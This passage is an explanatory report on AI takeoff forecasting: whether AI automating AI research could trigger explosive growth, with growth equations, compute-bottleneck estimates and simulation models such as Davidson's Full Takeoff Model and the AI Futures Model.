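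Tadepalli's 49% counts any lasting acceleration, however slight, and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it is not the probability of a fast takeoff. If λ is 0.6, returns are 1.07 and the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take about 35 months. They would take 40 months on an ordinary exponential, and someone watching the trend would struggle to tell the two apart.

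### Loops outside software

The growth equation has one loop, in which better software produces more research and therefore better software. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek treat the economy as a network of such loops. For example, better AI could also help design chips or earn money to buy more of them.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the resulting condition with a matrix covering everything that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1% increase in one item speeds up the accumulation of another, or of itself. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up its own progress by 0.7% and the other's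 by 0.5%. Progress in either one alone would fade, since 0.7 is below 1. But when both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.2%, so together they accelerate.

Chan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion, even if some tasks were hard to automate. Loops that include hardware are slower because factories take years to build. The network analysis therefore supports an eventual acceleration more than one within a few months.

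Several companies can also form a loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, which works like the *k* of Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Companies learn from each other's publications, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. If they exchange enough in these ways, the reproduction number for the whole industry can be above 1 even though each company's own number is below 1. Estimates based on one company could therefore understate the strength of the loop.

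Burtsev also shows why fast progress is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. In his basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company below the threshold can improve very quickly if its budget is growing, while one slightly above it may not visibly accelerate at first. In November, METR reported a near doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which is consistent with being above or below the threshold.

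### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of Ho and Whitfill apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, ask instead whether the present loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

*returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1*

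They use a value of 1 for the returns to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that produce it.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A regression on computing power gives a response of about 6.5, meaning that a model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points when it doubles. The product exceeds 1 if the response of research effort to capability is larger than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each point gained on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

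No study has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the past two years. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's employees have since reported a fourfold gain. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

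A rise of 16 points corresponds to growth in effective compute by a factor of *e^(16/6.5)*, or about 11.7. With returns of 1, research effort would have had to grow by the same factor for the loop to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest models could therefore be closer to the threshold than they would be at the average response. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains are still too small but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

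The result is very sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Published estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on the size of the models and on which stages of development they include. The threshold changes as follows if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
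|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, an actual fourfold gain would be enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of his uncertainty about an explosion, and all other inputs combined account for 24%.

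Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits the total. Suppose that training a model requires two procedures that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that procedure's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, but even cutting it to zero would only halve the total. AI may also become very good at well-defined optimisation without improving much at other work. Research would then accelerate while the effect on the economy remained modest.

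### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. It would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger according to the figures from Cunningham and colleagues. Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point. But he also expects diminishing returns to continue, so he doubts that runaway progress will follow without a major conceptual breakthrough.

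His evidence from inside the companies concerns reliability. To research a new model autonomously, an AI would have to complete a great many tasks in a row, including some that take people weeks or months. Even among OpenAI's research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models completed only 86% without human help. At that rate, a project of twenty such tasks would get through without help only about 5% of the time if the failures were independent. A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better, but someone would still have to step in when it failed to correct one.

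Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from their assumptions about how much AI helps now. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain at Anthropic. With the survey's figures, the gain is 2% to 4% per index point, and the loop in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is about 3.6 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range.

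Anthropic's figure is probably too high, so Naam's estimate plausibly describes the average strength of the loop so far. It is less informative about how long the loop will stay that weak. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the shortfall would fall to between 1.7 and 3.5 times, even with the survey's figures. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could do the same.

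### The companies' own figures

The most striking evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from AI companies. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, relay several of the companies' reports. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI says practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

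These figures measure how widely the companies use AI, but the input to the growth equation is the resulting increase in research. Writing code is only part of a researcher's work. If it took up a quarter of their time and AI did all of it instantly, they could get through only a third more work. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

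The 26% figure is closer to what the models need, but it doesn't mean that AI works alone on a quarter of Anthropic's research. Naam points out that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's data, but that the company recorded none that AI completed fully autonomously. If AI could do 26% of the tasks in Tadepalli's model, research output would at most increase to little more than double, even with unlimited compute. A twelvefold increase would require AI to do at least 62% of the tasks. The comparison is rough because AI also speeds up work that people lead. The 26% share could also grow quickly if it kept rising as it did between March and August.

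Self-reporting is another problem. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and a company that sells AI benefits from high figures. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. Some of its results are closer to a direct test. The company compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. This is evidence that the models' judgement on individual decisions is improving, but it doesn't show how much faster a whole project would go.

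The companies also publish different statistics, so their figures are hard to compare. It would help to know what share of research spending goes on running AI researchers. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 20% share means that adding 1% more AI labour increases research effort by 0.2%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without a starting point, that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the feedback loop, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would make AI labour one of the company's main research inputs.

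## Compute, data and generation time as limits on the loop

Even if AI labour becomes one of a company's main research inputs, the company still needs chips for experiments. Researchers can't know whether a new training method works until they train a model with it, and a thousand AI researchers sharing enough compute for ten would spend much of their time waiting. The growth equation omits this limit because labour is its only input. How far AI research can speed up without more chips depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

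### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*F = (γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1) ÷ σ*

- *F* is research output.
- *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour, human or AI. Both start at 1, which stands for today's level.
- *γ* (gamma) is the weight of compute.
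- *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input replaces the other. Below 1 the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Above 1 they are substitutes.

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the function simplifies to *F = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)*. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows from 1 to 10, output is 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited AI researchers would only double the amount of research.

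| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.893 | 2.9 | 16 | about 325 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

The limit also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Whitfill, one of the economists who later estimated the elasticity, says the best available figures are that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If those spending shares are the right weights, unlimited labour at an elasticity of 0.5 would raise output only 1.7-fold.

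Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion with fixed compute in each case. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and λ must exceed β. If σ equals 1, only labour's share of λ counts. For example, if labour and compute have equal weights, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, returns to research fall from 2 to 1, and progress is steadily exponential instead of explosive. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as they accumulate. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

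### Two estimates that disagree

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that no good estimate of this elasticity existed, but that inputs are often complementary elsewhere in the economy. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between compute and employees. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The elasticity, σ, measures the size of that response, so if a 1% rise in relative wages leads to 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

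The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58 across 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when raw compute was replaced with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

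The two results conflict because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the largest models need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, wages made up a shrinking share of research costs. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on an input as it gets cheaper, they are using it to replace other inputs, but if that input is getting more expensive, they probably cannot do without it.

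Neither number is reliable enough to use in a forecast. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, that final training runs took 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. The raw-compute estimate also falls from 2.58 to 0.893 when compute prices are calculated differently.

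The elasticity may also change during a takeoff. Whitfill points out that if it starts above 1 and later falls below 1, AI progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle. Companies' past choices cannot rule this out, because no company has ever had a thousand times more researchers than its chips could support.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The usual reply to the compute objection is that researchers can switch to work that needs less compute. With more labour, a company can design its experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas earlier and test the rest on small models. Eth and Davidson regard fixed compute as one of the two main obstacles to a software-driven explosion, but think there are plausible workarounds.

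In Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, extrapolating from smaller experiments is not enough by itself to cause an explosion. If results from a model a thousandth of the frontier size hold at full size, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this one-off gain leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones. More efficient algorithms do not help by themselves, because they improve the frontier AI model and the experiments in the same proportion.

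Small experiments are also less useful if the best ideas only show their value at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and swapped its components for older versions. Most swaps changed training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested since the older LSTM networks made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for other innovations added, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100 times.

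They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale bring the total to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

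Some of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress may therefore come from growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a "mixture of experts" transformer, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text. If a company trains this design with more compute every year but doesn't improve the algorithm, the design's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

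The improvements that work at every scale gave only a 2.6-fold gain in efficiency over eleven years, or 9% a year. If efficiency grew no faster than that while research staff more than doubled each year, as Tadepalli estimates they have, the returns to research would be about 0.1, far below the threshold of 1 for an explosion with fixed compute.

That figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a company with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover another architecture as important as the transformer and benefit from it at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if progress depends on scale, the gain at a fixed budget could be much greater when that budget is larger. Finding such an architecture would be difficult, since it might look unremarkable in a small test.

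The evidence for scale dependence is limited. The largest network Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and their extrapolation is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, found almost no sign that newer methods benefit more from scale. But it relied on published results from a period when compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The controlled experiments are better evidence that scale matters, although they cannot establish how much it matters for models of today's size.

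### Buying more chips

A company can spend the revenue from better models on more chips and data, so its compute need not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that companies already do this. They cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output with unlimited labour is always twice the level of compute. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so does the ceiling on research. A compute bottleneck would therefore limit the pace of research to what the supply of chips allows, but would not stop it. Research could keep accelerating only if the supply of chips accelerated too. One company can get ahead by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole needs more factories, electricity and capital.

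### Data and uneven progress

A shortage of data could hold back a company even if it has plenty of chips. A model cannot learn a skill from text that nobody has written, and Ord notes that many fields depend on knowledge that is hard to put into words or specific to one workplace. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so performance may level off on tasks where it cannot.

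One reply is that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that newer methods learn more from the same data. A model that learns twice as much from each page has, in effect, twice as much data. This helps more in fields with a lot of written material, such as programming, than in fields with very little. Cunningham and colleagues add that a growing AI economy generates new data, though collecting it takes time.

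Uneven progress of this kind is one reason an acceleration in AI research might barely affect the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output, and the feedback loop requires only the narrow ones.

Suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further efficiency gains by 1.2%, so efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% gain makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains. The combined figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows even as efficiency takes off. Progress limited to narrower abilities could still be harmful, since those abilities could include mathematics and most kinds of programming.

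A growth spurt, in which AI speeds up only some parts of the research, can also end because those parts soon reach their limits. If the code that runs a model's arithmetic already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. A spurt could still be large. If five parts of the process each had one such doubling left and the gains multiplied, efficiency would rise 32-fold, equal to about three years of progress at a threefold gain per year. The interactions that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggest that the real gain would be smaller. AI will probably help most where checking results takes little compute, such as in making models run faster, and least in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes a lot.

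### Making AI cheaper or making it more capable

In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI both gets cheaper to run on the tasks it can do (efficiency) and takes on more tasks (capability). The table shows how the two combine to affect research output, relative to a human-only laboratory, using his equation and his value of 0.61 for how easily one task substitutes for another.

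| AI labour relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 52 |

Compared with the top-left case, making AI a hundred times cheaper to run raises output by only about a third, because people still have to do half of the tasks. Extending AI to 80% of tasks without making it cheaper more than doubles output, but leaves too little AI labour to do all of those tasks well. Making both changes raises output twelvefold.

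Tadepalli's distinction differs from the everyday one because he counts doing a familiar task better as efficiency. A model that writes better code with the same resources has become more efficient in his sense, and so has one that chooses research directions better than any person. He assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task but not across research as a whole. The assumption about individual tasks is more believable for writing test code than for choosing research directions, where many mediocre suggestions may not add up to one excellent one.

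The cost that matters here is that of running a model, but most estimates of algorithmic progress concern the cost of training one. Tadepalli's main evidence is the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, this cost fell about 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). He combines this with lower estimates, mostly from training, to get about 2.5-fold a year.

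He estimates capability from METR's time horizon. If long research tasks are as common as they are in METR's task set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If half of all work still needed people, one doubling would reduce that share to a fifth, and a second would reduce it to 8%. But he attributes only 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. With compute fixed, a horizon that had been doubling every 131 days would take about 285 days to double.

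Even so, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations. Forecasters may therefore learn more about an explosion from the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance than from the next benchmark record. A shortage of compute for experiments, which his model leaves out, could still stop an explosion.

### The time each generation takes

More chips and better algorithms cannot remove every delay. An AI system improves its successor by writing code, running experiments and training a new model, which all take time. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain helped immediately. Ord (August 2026) shows that this assumption produces most of the infinities in such models.

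He replaces the continuous process with a series of generations. Each one takes a certain time and adds a certain amount of capability. Capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, however many generations there are.
- The gains in capability add up without bound.

Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if their durations have a finite sum. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet this condition because they add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but they do not meet it because their sum eventually passes any number. Larger gains per generation cannot compensate. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, so the year's total gain is finite however large each finite gain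 is.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. These systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

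Suppose that no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, for a total of three years and nine months. Every later doubling takes three months. The fifth arrives at year 4, when computing speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's version, and the ninth at year 5. Computing speed is then 512 times its starting level and growing sixteenfold a year, but it never becomes infinite.

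Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. In Solomonoff's example, it is faster than exponential until the three-month floor takes effect, and it would remain so afterwards if each generation brought a larger proportional gain than the last. In Ord's example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would be finite at every date but would rise about 310-fold in the first year, compared with roughly threefold at a constant 10% a month.

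Ord thinks generation time very likely has some minimum. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but those gains probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The other main obstacle Eth and Davidson identify is that training each new model could take months. AI could shorten training, but Ord expects the time to reach a minimum. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle into a much faster exponential rate, then level off near some limit.

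Whether a curve would eventually reach infinity matters little for the risks of a takeoff. Ord points out that AI research running at a constant ten times its human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year. Generation time affects how large the steps in that progress would be. Suppose that ten doublings of capability separate human-level AI from superintelligence and that each generation takes three months. A one-year takeoff would then consist of four generations, each nearly six times as capable as the one before. If each generation brought a single doubling, the takeoff would last two and a half years and there would be ten successive systems to test.

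## Two complete simulations of the path

Returns to research, chip supplies and generation times all change during a takeoff, and each affects the others. A simulation tracks them together by starting from today's values, calculating a short step forward, and using the results as inputs to the next step. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the whole economy, while the AI Futures Model focuses on research inside a single leading AI company.

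### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, calculates the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much effective compute has to grow after AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks before it could readily do every one. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put AI to work on a task within a year if they made it a priority. Even the lower milestone would be dramatic, since a fifth of the world's labour is worth about $10 trillion a year.

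Davidson's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, or a 10,000-fold increase, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is limited. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cover the distance, which gives about five orders of magnitude (300 × 300 = 90,000). Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and animals suggest only about two.

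The speed comes from a loop that begins with investment. Three quantities determine the effective compute of the largest training run:

*effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent*

Spending on research raises the first two, and spending on chips raises the third. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. The larger run produces AI that can do more tasks, including some of the research on algorithms and chips. Research then speeds up and the economy grows, so the next run has better algorithms, better chips and more funding. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets this out with three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

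If AI can do half of the tasks in a field of research, the human researchers can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much work on each task. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did. Davidson guesses that this could add at most another factor of four before the human half limited progress, so research speeds up by a factor of two to eight. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks, the speedup is between 1 ÷ (1−*x*) and 1 ÷ (1−*x*)^3. That is 1.25 to 2 times at 20% of tasks, and 4 to 64 times at 75%.

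Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. In the median results, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every two or three months when it is one year away.

### From eight years to three

If human investment alone moved the frontier by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Modelling investment in more detail lengthens this to about 12 years, and letting AI do part of the research shortens it to five years. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range he thought plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years.

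The median is shorter than his best-guess run partly because he rejected draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This reduced the median distance to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Some draws also made AI research easier to automate than other work.

Davidson did not adopt the simulated results unchanged:

| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
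|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

He made very fast takeoffs more likely because the model assumes smooth progress, and he gave a large jump near human level a probability of about 6%. He also allowed for slower takeoffs because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI, gathering data and moving people to new work. These adjustments barely change the median but make the range much wider.

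The model covers the period after human-level AI in less detail. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after human-level AI, because AI workers would increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold. This estimate depends on the limits on experiments and training time that Whitfill, Wu and Ord examine.

### Newer inputs, and Epoch's GATE

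The simulation's median date for full automation was 2043. Another run, on the model's website, gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. Newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, partly because Davidson cautiously assumed that the algorithms relevant to human-level AI would double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year. The economists led by a METR researcher use a tripling each year. Davidson noted that a faster rate would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

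In a simpler model from METR, Thomas Kwa assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or by 1.1 orders of magnitude. At that pace, Davidson's four orders of magnitude would take roughly 3.6 years instead of eight, even without further acceleration from AI.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch wrote the code for Davidson's model. Epoch also built its own model, GATE. Both models derive the compute needed for human-level AI from estimates about the brain, and in both, growth in the wider economy feeds back into AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project, human-level AI arrives in 2034 with GATE's median inputs. The group adds that neither model's creators claim it describes the period after full automation well.

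### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025, partly to cover that later period. The model bases its compute requirement on test results instead of the brain. It divides AI research into coding and research taste, which is the ability to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from their results.

The first stage ends with an automated coder. The model starts from the trend in METR's time horizon, converts a required horizon into effective compute, and then allows the rate of progress to change. Progress slows if companies can no longer increase their chips and staff at the current rate. It speeds up as AI helps with research, and if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

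In the second stage, AI improves from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher, which has the research taste of the best human and makes human researchers obsolete. Once coding takes almost no effort, compute for experiments limits the pace, so it matters more how much is learned from each experiment. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 revision, Lifland estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much from each experiment as a median one. A company limited to 100 experiments a month could therefore gain as much by moving from median to top research taste as by running another 300 experiments.

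The third stage covers the period after AI has taken over all of the research. One milestone is AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the stage ends beyond superintelligence, near whatever limit intelligence has. In the model, an AI is superintelligent if it exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. In some runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more chips.

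### The ratio between successive doublings

Whether the third stage accelerates by itself depends on a ratio called *b*. This is the time it takes for AI's speedup of software research to double, divided by the time the previous doubling took. For example, it could be the time to go from a 20-fold to a 40-fold speedup, divided by the time to go from 10-fold to 20-fold. If *b* is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

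Three estimates determine *b*: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The calculation counts only improvements in taste, and leaves out new chips, further gains in coding and any upper limit on intelligence.

With Lifland's median inputs, *b* is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But *b* is below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it is below 0.7, the value in the group's earlier model. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take about 22 months with *b* at 1.2, 15 months at 1 and eight months at 0.7.

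Takeoff can still be fast with a value above 1, because the company keeps buying chips and AI keeps getting better at coding. In the model, the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence is 26% within one year and 43% within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. He reasoned that the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

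The adjustment to the three-year figure is large. His 60% depends heavily on how soon AI could speed up chip production, which the model does not represent. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments, but he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. He also thinks disputes over how to model takeoff matter more than better measurements of the inputs.

In the simulations, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. Among runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below the old model's value, about twice the share in all runs. Kokotajlo doubts that the pattern holds. He suspects that takeoff could be extremely fast if human-level AI comes late, because companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of compute by then and the first methods to reach that level will use it inefficiently.

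### Why the coding date moved after *AI 2027*

The group's earlier forecasts accompanied *AI 2027* (2025), in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote out one possible future period by period, using trend extrapolations, war games and expert comments. After reaching an ending, they discarded the draft and repeated the process. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the scenario passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

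Lifland says on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The group's median was never 2027. By publication, 2027 was still the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later because it could arrive decades after 2027 but only a few years before.

A separate timelines model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. This milestone is somewhat more demanding than the automated coder. With median inputs, the December 2025 model gave December 2031, which is three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

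- Less help from AI before coding is fully automated accounts for two years.
- Slower expected growth in the company's compute and staff accounts for one year.
- Including compute for experiments, which the old model left out, accounts for one year.
- Other changes to the inputs, mostly about time horizons, account for one year.

The first item includes a conceptual mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This ignores that ideas get harder to find. In Jones's growth equation with *β* at 0.3, permanently doubling research productivity eventually makes efficiency about ten times higher than it would have been (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10), but its growth rate falls back to where it was. If efficiency had been tripling every year, that gain equals about two years of progress in total, whereas under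 the old assumption developers would have gained an extra year of progress every year.

The old model also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder, partly because of a programming error. Lifland had suspected the model had problems he could not identify, and put his own median at 2030 instead of the model's December 2028. He now thinks his own judgement looks more accurate than the model's estimate.

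### METR's simpler model

Even with these mistakes corrected, the predicted date for the automated coder depends on a number that nobody can measure well. Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 inputs and that changing just one of them, the input for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, can move that date from 2028 to 2049.

Kokotajlo's comparison gives a smaller range. In December 2025, replacing faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth delayed his date by five years, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential version gave 2030. A date of 2049 therefore requires more pessimistic values than he considers likely, although a few years of data cannot rule them out.

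Kwa's alternative has eight inputs and does not use time horizons. It adds automation to the growth equation:

*rate of change of A = (L ÷ (1−f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)*

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is human research labour and *C* is compute.
- *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so at 50% automation each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much.
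- *α* and *ζ* are how much research gains from extra labour and extra compute.
- *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Compute contributes more than labour in this model. If *α* is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% automation puts 50 times as much human labour on each remaining task but makes research only about 2.2 times as fast.

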